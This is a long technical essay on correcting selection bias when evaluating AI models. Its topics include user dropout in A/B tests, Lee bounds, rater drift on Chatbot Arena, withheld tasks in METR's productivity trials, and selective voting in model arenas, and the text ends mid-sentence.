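The chance of staying must depend on both user type and model version. Suppose an analyst pools the versions and uses retention rates of 85% for casual users and 55% for experts. Dividing each weighted total by the sum of the weights then gives 63.1% for the new version and 63.9% for the old, which hides most of the difference between them.

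The correction can also increase the bias. Suppose again that 40% of all experts given the new version are satisfied, but that satisfied experts are more likely to stay. Of the 300 who remain, 240 (80%) are satisfied, compared with 160 of the 700 who left. The true figure for all users is still 57.5%. The raw average is 76.3%, and weighting raises it to 77.5%, because each remaining expert now counts as 3.3 experts. The retention rates are the same as before, so the analyst can't detect the problem from them. Asking a random sample of the experts who left would reveal it.

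Some statisticians doubt that weighting to correct for dropout is worthwhile. Metten, Costet and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse probability weighting to handle attrition in cohort studies*, simulated studies of 1,000 people in which about 60% took part in the follow-up. They tried 18 sets of variables for predicting who would respond and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. Weighting did not reduce bias, and it made the estimates less precise. In one scenario where both the exposure and the outcome affected participation, every method underestimated a true coefficient of 0.5 by 0.02 to 0.03.

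This is largely because Metten and colleagues estimated a regression coefficient that was the same for everyone, so it didn't matter much which people remained. In the A/B test, the new version raises satisfaction by 5 points among casual users and lowers it by 20 among experts, so the average effect depends on the mix of users, which the weights restore. Metten and colleagues' results are still a good reason not to expect weights to remove the bias from a direct link between satisfaction and leaving.

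### Updating the weights as users leave

Users leave at different times and often because of something that happened after the test began. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* describes the usual approach, which is to calculate weights at every time point from each person's earlier treatment and characteristics. The weight for someone still present after t periods is

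1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)

where each p is the chance of staying through that period, among users who were present at its start and had the same version, pre-treatment variables and logged behaviour up to then.

Suppose 1,000 people start using a coding assistant, and half of them have a crash in week 1. Half of those who had a crash leave before week 2, as do 20% of the others. In week 2, 60% of the remaining users who had a crash in week 1 have another, and 20% of those who didn't have their first. After that, half of the users who had a crash in week 2 leave, as do 20% of the others.

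| Crashes | Present in week 3 | Satisfied | Weight | Satisfied users represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weeks | 75 | 15 | 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4 | 60 |
| Week 1 only | 80 | 40 | 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 | 100 |
| Week 2 only | 40 | 20 | 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5 | 50 |
| Neither week | 256 | 192 | 1/(0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.56 | 300 |

Of the 451 people still present, 59% are satisfied, but weighting lowers the figure to 51%. Weights built from week 1 crashes alone would give 54%, because they don't account for the crashes that drove people away in week 2.

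Reweighting again requires that leaving be unrelated to later satisfaction among users with the same logged history, and that some users with every kind of history remain. The weights are multiplied together over time, so in a long test a few people with unusual histories can dominate the average.

*Whose education matters for later-life health trajectories?* applied the method to a panel of older people in China, about 13% of whom dropped out. It built weights from health and other measures taken in the previous period. People with more difficulty in daily tasks were more likely to drop out, but the dropout models explained little of the variation in who left (R² was at most 0.03). An R² that low could mean that people left almost at random or for reasons the study didn't measure.

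*Trajectories of late‐life job insecurity and labor force participation* used an American panel in which 12.0% of participants died and 22.5% dropped out before a cognitive test. The researchers modelled death and dropout separately, multiplied the two weights, and capped the most extreme 1% of final weights at each end. Capping limits the influence of a few people but can bring back some bias. Multiplying by a weight for death makes the survivors represent people who died, so the estimate describes a group in which nobody had died.

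Similarly, the coding assistant's 51% is the satisfaction the team would see in week 3 if nobody had left. That may be a sensible target when people left because a trial licence ran out, but for people who gave up on the product, it describes sessions that never took place.

### Users who would stay with either version

Another quantity to estimate is the effect in a group whose membership the treatment can't change, such as the users who would rate under either version. Frangakis and Rubin named this way of grouping people "principal stratification" in 2002. Rubin illustrates the method with an imaginary drug and a quality-of-life score.

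| Patients who would | Share | Average score with the drug | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Live only with the drug | 40% | 600 | – |
| Live only without it | 20% | – | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – |

The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%. It also raises the quality-of-life score by 200 points among patients who would live either way, the only group with a score under both treatments. But survivors average 700 with the drug and 750 without it, so the drug seems to reduce quality of life. Most of the treated survivors are frail patients whom the drug kept alive.

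Two versions of a deployed model should be compared among always-stayers, the users who would stay with either version. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that randomisation identifies the share of people who survive under each treatment, but not the share who would survive under both. In the A/B test, 80% of experts stay with the old version and 30% with the new, so always-stayers could make up anywhere from 10% to 30% of experts.

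Critics question whether such a group is useful for making decisions. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* points out that nobody knows who belongs to it, that it may be small or empty, and that estimating the effect within it can require assumptions no experiment could test. A product team can't release a version only to always-stayers, because it can't identify them. Membership can also change from one follow-up to the next, according to *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026). If the estimated effect rises between the first month and the sixth, the reason may be that users who would have stayed for six months differ from those who would have stayed for one, not that the version became more helpful.

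### Trimming the stayers

The analyst can't identify the always-stayers but can put limits on the effect among them. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, did this for Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Applicants had been randomly assigned to the programme or a control group, but only those with jobs had wages. Four years later, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group were employed.

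Suppose the programme helped some people into work and kept nobody out of it. Then everyone employed in the control group would have had a job either way, but about 6.8% of those employed in the programme group had one only because of the programme. Lee couldn't tell which 6.8%, so he worked out the two extreme cases. Removing the lowest-paid 6.8% gives the highest possible average for the rest, and removing the highest-paid 6.8% gives the lowest. Comparing each average with the control group's put the programme's effect on wages between about −2% and +9%. Filling in the missing wages with extreme values had given limits of −75% and +80%.

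The method depends on monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment changes selection in only one direction. The new version in the A/B test violates this assumption. Retention rises from 80% to 90% among casual users and falls from 80% to 30% among experts, so the new version causes some casual users to stay and some experts to leave. An analyst who sees only the overall rates of 80% and 60% would not notice the violation.

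*Generalized Lee Bounds* (Semenova, 2020) allows the direction of the effect on staying to differ between groups defined by pre-treatment variables. The analyst trims within each group, then averages the limits, weighting each group by its number of always-stayers. In the A/B test, suppose that every casual user who would stay with the old version would also stay with the new one, and that every expert who would stay with the new version would also stay with the old one. There are then 800 always-stayers among the casual users and 300 among the experts. The outcome is now satisfaction in the second month, which exists only for people who stayed, and the percentages are the same as before.

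- **Casual users:** 100 of the new version's 900 stayers are extra. Without them, between 575 and 675 of the remaining 800 are satisfied, or 71.9% to 84.4%. The old version's figure is 70%, so the new version's effect is between +1.9 and +14.4 points.
- **Experts:** 500 of the old version's 800 stayers are extra. The remaining 300 could all be satisfied or all dissatisfied. The new version's figure is 40%, so its effect is between −60 and +40 points.

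Averaging with weights of 800 and 300 gives limits of −15.0 and +21.4 points. The new version is better for the casual always-stayers, but it could be better or worse for always-stayers overall. If satisfaction within each type is unrelated to who would stay, the overall effect is (800 × 5 − 300 × 20) / 1,100, or −1.8 points.

An analyst who ignored user type would trim 400 of the old version's 1,600 stayers and conclude that the effect was between −20.4 and +12.9 points. This range wrongly excludes gains between 12.9 and 21.4 points, which are consistent with the data.

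Semenova found that monotonicity also fails for Job Corps as a whole. When the direction was allowed to vary, the estimated effect on wages 90 weeks after assignment was 4.0% to 4.6%, slightly below the 4.9% from a replication of Lee's method. The correction was small there, but it may not be for a product whose new version pleases one type of user and repels another.

Even within a type, monotonicity may be too strong an assumption. Some casual users might leave because they dislike the new version, even though more casual users stay overall. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) relaxes the assumption for cases where only a small fraction of people go against the general direction. The assumption can be dropped entirely if the two retention rates add up to more than 100%, as they do for both types here, a result Lee credits to a 2003 paper by Zhang and Rubin. At least 70% of casual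 users must then be always-stayers, and the effect among them lies between −12.1 and +30.7 points. Because this range includes zero, the data no longer show that the new version is better even for them.

Lee also notes that when both groups have equal retention and monotonicity holds, comparing the stayers gives an unbiased estimate without trimming. Equal retention alone is weak evidence that the comparison is unbiased, because gains among casual users can cancel losses among experts. A simple check is to compare the types of user who remain in each group. Here, experts are half of the old version's stayers but only a quarter of the new version's.

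### Counting departure as a result

The team could count users who are still using the model and are satisfied, an outcome that is defined even for those who left. This gives 52.0% for the old version (1,040 of 2,000) and 39.8% for the new one (795 of 2,000). Because the versions were randomly assigned, the 12.3-point difference is a causal effect.

The drawback of such composite outcomes, according to *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021), is that they mix the effect on survival with the effect on the original outcome. In the A/B test, most of the difference comes from the experts who left. The result also depends on how bad a departure is judged to be. Rubin objects to giving dead patients a score of zero because this builds into the data a value judgment that people may disagree about.

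A team can make the judgment explicit by assigning a departed user a value v, on a scale where a satisfied user counts as 1 and a dissatisfied one as 0. The old version scores 0.52 + 0.20v and the new one scores 0.3975 + 0.40v, so the old version scores higher unless v is above about 0.61. A team that sees departure as a failure doesn't need an exact value. But if many experts left because they had finished their project, a high value might be reasonable. Publishing retention next to the combined score lets readers apply their own value of v.

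### Raters who become harder to please

Some raters stay and change their standards. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models with fixed versions, so a change in the votes on a pair couldn't come from an update to either model.

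For the same pairs of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet voters who did choose a winner were no less likely to choose the stronger model as 2024 went on.

Across the whole site, the rejection rate was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Yet the models had improved so much that one from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023. Tracking only the rejection rate would have missed this improvement.

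Harder prompts could also make an unchanged model look worse. The trend was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues controlled for language, difficulty, length and other features of the conversation, and 1.30 among easy English prompts. It also persisted in models whose answers kept the same average length, which makes it less likely that companies made hidden changes to how they ran them. The log contains no prompt text, so these checks may have missed some change in what people asked. For such a change to account for the whole trend, prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation in votes, assuming unmeasured features mattered as much as measured ones, whereas the measured features explain 2%.

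The voters also changed. Among voter identifiers seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes from the same identifier rose by 1.90 points a month. It rose by 2.30 when the same identifier judged the same pair again more than a month later, though this estimate is less precise. Newer voters were also stricter from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined.

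### Why reweighting the raters isn't enough

Suppose a model stays the same all year. In January, half its raters are programmers, who reject 30% of answers, and the others reject 10%, so the average rejection rate is 20%. By December, 70% of raters are programmers. They now reject 40%, the others reject 20%, and the average is 34%. Weighting the December ratings back to January's mix lowers the average to 30%, which is still 10 points too high because weights only change how much each rating counts, and every December rating reflects the raters' stricter standards.

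Having the same people judge a frozen model over the same months can show how much of the deployed model's 14-point rise in rejections comes from changes in the raters. If the frozen model's rejection rate also rises by 14 points, from 25% to 39%, there is no sign that the deployed model has become worse. If it rises to only 35%, the deployed model has lost 4 points relative to the frozen one. This comparison can remove the effects of changes in both the mix of raters and their standards, provided those changes affect the two models equally.

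Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted that change from the model's results. The average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse, compared with three afterwards. One appeared to improve.

The rise was also similar for weak, middling and strong pairs, at 1.63 to 1.76 points a month, which supports subtracting the same amount from each. That subtraction may not work for a model that raters almost never reject. Frozen models still receive new prompts, so Chen and colleagues suggest using saved answers to fixed prompts as a stricter reference. With saved answers, a company also doesn't have to give customers an outdated model.

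An A/B test avoids much of the problem because both groups rate during the same weeks. But in a long test, people who get the better version may come to expect more from it, which would reduce its advantage in the ratings. On Arena, seeing a stronger model in the previous vote didn't make people harsher in the next one, but that is weak evidence about months of use. Having both groups rate the same saved answers would help detect a difference in what they expect.

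Removing the drift isn't always right. If people need more from a model than they did a year ago, a fall in satisfaction is real even though the model is the same. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both a current measure and one with a fixed standard.

### The people who can be followed

Studying change within raters requires people who come back. The figure of 1.90 points comes from 24,508 identifiers, which made up 6% of those used to judge frozen pairs but accounted for 29% of the votes. The people using them chose to keep comparing models, and they may have changed differently from those who left.

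Suppose half of all voters would become stricter by 4 points a month and the other half wouldn't change, so the average change is 2 points. If 10% of the first half and 30% of the second are still voting a month later, the average change among returning voters is only 1 point. If those return rates are swapped, it is 3 points. Departure weights could correct this only if the logged variables accounted for who came back.

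The estimate from first votes doesn't require anyone to return, but people who joined in 2024 may have differed from those who joined in 2023 for reasons unrelated to rising standards. The identifiers also come from network addresses, so several people in one office may look like a single voter. Since returning voters and newcomers both became stricter, rising standards are a good explanation, but the size of the change is less certain.

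People can also change their minds about a particular answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight participants a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with AI models, and to rate them again if it later detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, when participants' trust in an answer changed, it usually fell, often after they had checked the answer against other sources.

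A frozen reference can't correct for this, because the participants had learned something about the answer itself. The team has to decide whether it wants the first opinion or the later one, which is harder to collect. Only 71 of the 182 conversations had a second rating. The extension requested one only when it detected a related event, so advice that people ignored was less likely to get a second rating.

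## User experiments in which participants withhold tasks or drop out

User experiments can measure a model's usefulness without relying on voluntary ratings, for example by timing people as they work with or without it. But participants still decide whether to join, and some designs also let them choose their tasks and leave tasks unfinished. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into all of these problems in two trials that tested whether AI speeds up programmers.

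For the first trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task (A = 1) or not (A = 0). The outcome, Y, was the time they reported spending. Over 246 completed tasks, the work took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

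METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| | First trial | Follow-up, returning programmers | Follow-up, new programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

In the follow-up, AI now seemed to save time, although both newer intervals include zero. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the follow-up an unreliable guide to AI's effect, mainly because of who took part and what they worked on.

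### Before the coin flip and after it

The follow-up lost tasks in three ways, according to METR (2026). Some programmers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand. Some programmers were also less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

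Of the three behaviours, only abandoning a task after assignment is post-treatment selection. Programmers withhold tasks because they expect random assignment, but they do so before they know its result. Withholding tasks and declining to join therefore leave the comparison valid for the submitted tasks if programmers finish them all, but it may not be valid for all the tasks that programmers do.

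Suppose programmers have 100 tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 10% on half of them and by 50% on the other half, an average gain of 30%. If the programmers withhold 40% of the high-gain tasks, 50 low-gain and 30 high-gain tasks enter the trial, and the average gain is

(50 × 10 + 30 × 50) / 80 = 25%

Averaging the logarithms of the times, as METR's regression does, would change the 25% and 30% to 28% and 33% but leave a similar gap.

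METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That follows if the missing tasks and programmers would actually gain more from AI, not merely if the programmers expect them to. In the first trial, programmers' expectations were wrong even about the direction of the average effect.

### The log that would make reweighting valid

Weighting could recover the 30% if the log contained every task, including the withheld ones, with the gain that the programmer predicted for each. In the example, programmers submit all the low-gain tasks and 60% of the high-gain ones, so each submitted high-gain task counts as 1/0.6 tasks:

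(50 × 10 + (30/0.6) × 50) / 100 = 30%

Reweighting requires that, among tasks with the same prediction, the withheld ones would gain as much on average as the submitted ones. The predictions don't have to be accurate. If programmers predicted a gain of 70% for the tasks that actually gain 50%, the weights would be the same, because they depend only on how often programmers submit tasks with each prediction.

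A predicted percentage change in completion time may not explain why programmers withhold tasks. Working without AI could turn a 2-hour task into a 20-hour one, or a 2-minute task into a 20-minute one. The ratio is the same, but few people would mind losing 18 minutes. The log should therefore include the predicted time both with AI and without it. Positivity would fail if programmers withheld every task that would take 20 hours by hand.

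To correct for withheld tasks, researchers would need programmers to list all their tasks and make their forecasts before deciding which to submit. In METR's first trial, programmers made forecasts only for tasks they had already submitted. To correct for people who decline to join, researchers would also need data on everyone they invited, such as how much each person already used AI.

The full list also depends on which tasks the researchers want to study. A note on task substitution by METR (2026) describes an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code, and she starts writing eight pieces a day along with the four documents. Her old day's work would now take six hours, a saving of 25%. Her new day's work would take 12 hours without AI and takes eight with it, a saving of 33%. Participants in METR's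 trials choose their tasks knowing that they may or may not have AI, so their lists probably fall between the old day's work and the new day's.

### Reanalysing the follow-up

A blogger, TFD (2026), used METR's published data to look for differences between tasks and between programmers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that programmers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the others. Splitting the tasks this way is safe because the programmers made their forecasts before the coin flip. The gap between the groups is less certain, since TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it made the gap larger.

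These figures limit how far weighting by forecast could move the estimate. If withheld tasks gain as much as submitted tasks in the same forecast group, the average for these programmers must lie between 5% and 12%, however many tasks they withheld. A much higher average would be possible only if withheld tasks differed from submitted ones with similar forecasts, or if the programmers who stayed away differed from those who joined.

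TFD also made a rough allowance for both possibilities by assuming that half of all tasks and half of all programmers were missing, with gains near the top of the observed range. The calculation has three steps:

1. **Tasks:** Add the 7-point gap between the forecast groups to the overall 6%, then average the result with the original 6%.
2. **Programmers:** Make the same adjustment to the highest estimate for any one programmer, which was 25%.
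3. **Both:** Average the two results, which gives a speed-up of about 20%.

TFD acknowledges that this can't truly correct for selection, because the data contain nothing about the missing cases. Some of the assumptions probably make the figure too high. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of programmers who withheld any tasks, so the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller, and the highest of many individual estimates is usually high partly by chance. But 20% isn't an upper limit either, because AI would cut the time by 90% on a task that takes 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it.

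### Tasks abandoned after assignment

Unfinished tasks can make a useless tool look harmful. Suppose AI has no effect on speed, and each group contains 50 one-hour tasks and 50 five-hour tasks. Programmers finish everything when they can use AI, but otherwise abandon 20 of the long tasks. The average time is 3 hours with AI and

(50 × 1 + 30 × 5) / 80 = 2.5 hours

without it, so AI appears to make the work take 20% longer. Weighting the finished tasks by forecast length would correct this if the forecasts accounted for which tasks programmers gave up. They may not. In METR's first trial, programmers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because the work proved too hard, which a forecast could easily have missed. Without a good model of who gives up, trimming can still put limits on the effect among tasks that programmers would finish either way, as it did for users who would stay with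 either version.

Programmers in that trial also left seven tasks unfinished without AI and six with it. Becker and colleagues checked whether this mattered by excluding programmers with unfinished tasks. The slowdown was 21% among those who finished everything and 42% among those who finished all the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. But this check also selects people by what they did after assignment. A programmer whose hardest tasks were assigned to be done without AI was more likely to leave one unfinished and be excluded. Those who remained would tend to have had easier tasks without AI, which again makes AI look slow.

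A rough calculation is more reassuring about the seven unfinished tasks, which would have had to take about 18 times as long as finished tasks with similar forecasts to cancel the 19% slowdown. The 24 dropped tasks could matter more, because if all of them had also been tasks without AI, they would have had to take only a little over twice as long. Becker and colleagues reviewed the dropped tasks, asked the programmers about them, and found no sign that the programmers dropped them because of the assignment.

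Another check is to compare the sizes of the two groups. Programmers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so the counts are only weak evidence that tasks disappeared from one group. METR also assigned 25 early tasks by a different method.

### Excluding people who fail a check

Researchers can create the same bias themselves when they discard participants who ignored instructions or didn't use the tool. In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres reviewed 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. Almost half (46.7%) controlled for something the treatment could have affected or used it to select cases. About a quarter of the 75 articles dropped cases or analysed a subset on that basis.

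To show how badly this can go wrong, they ran an experiment in which about 1,200 people read a short biography of a Colorado judge. For a random group, the biography also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But it appeared to raise support by 0.26 points among people who thought her politics were close to their own, and to lower it by 0.46 points among the others.

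The reversal happened because participants were asked about her politics after reading the biography. The mention of Trump made her seem more conservative, which changed who felt close to her. Among participants who felt close to her, those who had read about Trump averaged 4.6 on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 3.7 in the other group. Equal pass rates alone wouldn't make such a check safe, for the same reason that equal retention rates alone don't make dropout safe.

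In METR's first trial, programmers used no AI on 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks for which the researchers had labelled usable screen recordings. Discarding such tasks can bias the estimate of AI's effect. Suppose AI has no effect on how long tasks take, and programmers allowed to use it do so on 80 two-hour tasks but not on 20 half-hour ones. Without the 20 short tasks, the average is 2 hours with AI, compared with 1.7 hours in a group with the same mix of tasks but no AI, so AI appears to make tasks take 18% longer. Keeping every task avoids this bias and measures the effect of allowing AI, which is what Becker and colleagues set out to estimate.

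Researchers can safely exclude people who fail a check before random assignment, and can adjust for anything recorded by then. In the first trial, tasks where AI was allowed took 34% longer on average before adjustment, but by chance those tasks had also been forecast to take longer. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%.

### Changing the experiment

METR has proposed several new designs that address different causes of missing tasks, and in November 2026 it piloted a variation on one of them.

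| Design | Declining to join | Withholding tasks | Abandoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| A fixed task, with or without AI | Still possible | Impossible | Still possible |
| Each programmer works only with AI or only without it | More likely | Less likely | Still possible |
| A fixed task, with a newer or older AI model | Less likely | Impossible | Still possible |

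Higher pay might reduce this selection, since METR paid programmers a third as much in the follow-up as in the first trial. However, METR attributes most of the selection to programmers' rising expectations of AI. Disallowing AI on a tenth of tasks instead of half might also help, because programmers would give up less by joining. The analyst could adjust for the uneven split, but the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision.

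If each programmer works only with AI or only without it, they should list their tasks before learning which group they are in. Otherwise those without AI may choose work that is easy to do by hand, and the two groups will no longer have comparable tasks. Assigning each programmer to only one group also requires more participants, because the experiment can't compare the same person's work with and without AI.

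METR has also used methods that don't require anyone to give up AI, but these have selection problems too. METR (2026) analysed coding transcripts and estimated that AI made seven of its staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The analysis included only tasks on which they had chosen to use a coding agent, and its author treats the figures as a soft upper bound. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed had responded. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated productivity from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced, and writes that a randomised trial was by then impossible because programmers preferred to use AI.

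The November pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this obstacle by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants had less reason to refuse and couldn't choose the task, though those given the older model might still be more likely to quit. The pilot doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it, and it covers only one task. But a team deciding whether to replace one deployed version with another needs this kind of comparison, and could repeat it with a random sample of its users' tasks.

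## Pairwise votes between two answers

METR's pilot compared two models by how fast people worked with each. A cheaper way is to show a user both models' answers to her prompt and ask which she prefers. Most users leave without voting. By April 2025 Arena, the company behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, had shown users tens of millions of pairs of answers and collected a little over 3 million votes.

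Mediator reweighting can correct a win rate for these missing votes if the prompt and the logged features of the two answers account for who votes. It fails if users who prefer one model are more likely to vote than users who prefer the other, even when the prompts and answers are similar.

### Weighting votes by refusals

The notation carries over with small changes. Arenas call one prompt with its two answers a battle.

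| Symbol | In a pairwise vote |
|---|---|
| A | The pair of models, and so the pair of answers, that the user sees |
| X | Facts fixed before the models answer, such as the prompt's topic and language |
| L | Logged features of both answers, such as length, formatting or a refusal |
| S | 1 if the user votes, 0 if she doesn't |
| Y | 1 if she prefers the first answer, 0 if she prefers the second |

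The win rate of a new model over an old one is E[Y(a)] for a single pair a, so estimating it doesn't involve subtracting the mean of a second arm. A user who reads both answers usually has a preference whether or not she votes, but the win rate can't include users who close the page before reading them, because they have no preference to count.

Suppose a new model refuses 10% of prompts. Users prefer its answer in 10% of the comparisons where it refuses and in 65% of the rest. Refusals annoy users, so they vote after 30% of refusals but only 5% of other answers.

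| New model's answer | Battles | Users who prefer it | Votes | Votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2,000 | 200 | 600 | 60 |
| Anything else | 18,000 | 11,700 | 900 | 585 |
| All | 20,000 | 11,900 (59.5%) | 1,500 | 645 (43%) |

The new model wins 59.5% of battles but only 43% of votes, so the raw count puts the two models in the wrong order. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its chance restores the true figure:

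(60/0.30 + 585/0.05) / 20,000 = 59.5%

A refusal is a mediator here because the choice of model affects refusals, and refusals affect the user's preference. The result follows from Zhang and Lu's theorem, whose main condition is that, within each row of the table, users who don't vote have the same preferences as those who do.

The analyst also has to know how often the new model refused when nobody voted. An arena's operator has that information, but outsiders often get only the votes. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, publishes more. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes its July 2026 release, which has 641,277 conversation turns and about 208,000 reactions, so about two thirds of turns have no reaction. The share of conversations without one must be smaller, since a conversation can run for several turns and usually gets a single vote. Zilinskas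 and colleagues dropped the turns without votes, as earlier ranking studies had done, but another researcher could use them to model who votes.

The number of turns may indicate how close a contest is, because Compar:IA and Chatbot Arena both let users keep chatting until they can pick a winner. But keen users probably chat longer and also vote more often, so using the number of turns as L would bias the weights unless keenness were also measured. Extra turns also give users more to judge. In single-turn battles on Compar:IA, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 30% higher odds of winning, compared with 7% higher odds after several turns. Users chose whether to continue, so this difference may come from differences in users and prompts.

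### Controlling for style instead of weighting by it

Arenas already use logged features of answers for another purpose, "style control", which adds differences in length and formatting to the regression that produces the scores. In the refusal example, a regression that controlled for refusals would give 65%, the new model's win rate when it answers. Weighting gives 59.5%, which is lower because it also counts the prompts the model refuses. As with the vaccine and infection, controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect that weighting for selection keeps.

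Style control can change a model's rank a great deal. Turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. In Zilinskas and colleagues' own analysis, adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. They compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks and found no evidence that controlling for formatting brought the rankings closer to the benchmarks. Clear formatting may make an answer better, in which case controlling for it removes some real quality from the estimate. Style control also doesn't correct for missing votes, because the regression uses only the battles where somebody voted.

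### Two given answers or an average over prompts

Within each row of the refusal table, the raw votes are already right: 60 of 600 is 10%, and 585 of 900 is 65%. Only the mix of rows is wrong. This is why the preference between two given answers needs no weights if voting depends only on the prompt and the answers. In symbols,

P(Y = 1 ∣ prompt, both answers, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 ∣ prompt, both answers)

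Everyone counted on either side of this equation has seen the same prompt and answers, so voters and non-voters differ only by chance. An average win rate covers many prompts and answers, and those that make people more likely to vote are over-represented among the votes. The analyst has to reweight them to match their share of all battles.

The equation fails if voting also depends on who the user is. Suppose half the people who see a pair of answers are programmers, and 80% of the programmers and 40% of the others prefer the first answer. Overall, 60% prefer it. If 15% of the programmers vote and only 5% of the others do, the first answer gets 70% of the votes. Logging occupation and including it in X would correct this. Compar:IA requires no account and collects little information about its visitors, which makes such a correction difficult. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn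 in *compar:IA* that self-selection influences the platform's leaderboard.

### When people vote because of what they prefer

Now suppose that 60% of users prefer the new model's answer, but users who prefer the old model are twice as likely to vote, perhaps because they are used to it and resent the change. In 10,000 battles, 6,000 users prefer the new model and 5% of them vote, which gives 300 votes. The other 4,000 prefer the old model and 10% of them vote, which gives 400. The new model wins 300 of 700 votes, or 42.9%.

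A general rule follows from the same arithmetic. Let p be the true share of users who prefer the first answer, s₁ the chance that such a user votes, and s₀ the chance that a user who prefers the second answer votes. Votes for the first answer make up p·s₁ of all battles, and votes for the second make up (1 − p)·s₀. Dividing one by the other gives the odds among votes:

observed odds = [p / (1 − p)] × (s₁ / s₀)

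Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

observed log-odds = true log-odds + log(s₁ / s₀)

In the example, the true log-odds are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and log(1/2) = −0.693. Their sum is −0.288, which corresponds to 42.9%. This is the same formula as for thumbs ratings, with κ equal to s₀/s₁.

The error depends only on the ratio of the two chances of voting. If every user were ten times as likely to vote, there would be ten times as many votes but the same 42.9%. Weighting by logged features removes the error only if, among battles with the same logged features, both models' supporters are equally likely to vote. If the old model's supporters vote twice as often as the new model's, both after refusals and after ordinary answers, weighting by refusals leaves the error in place within each group.

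### What selective voting does to Bradley-Terry scores

Arenas turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one score. The log-odds that model i beats model j equal the difference between their scores, βᵢ − βⱼ. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores so that a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one.

The scores are right if s₁/s₀ is 1 for every pair, but they become biased when the ratio varies by model. Suppose three models have true ratings of 1,100, 1,050 and 1,000, and users who prefer the third model's answer are twice as likely to vote as users who prefer another model's answer. Perhaps the third model's good answers are funny, and people enjoy rewarding them.

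| Battle | True share preferring the first-named | Share among votes |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 57% | 57% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 64% | 47% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 57% | 40% |

Doubling the odds adds 400 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 120 points, so the fitted ratings are 1,100, 1,050 and 1,120, and the worst model ranks first.

The votes contain no sign that anything is wrong. If users who prefer model i vote with a chance proportional to cᵢ, the observed log-odds for every pair are

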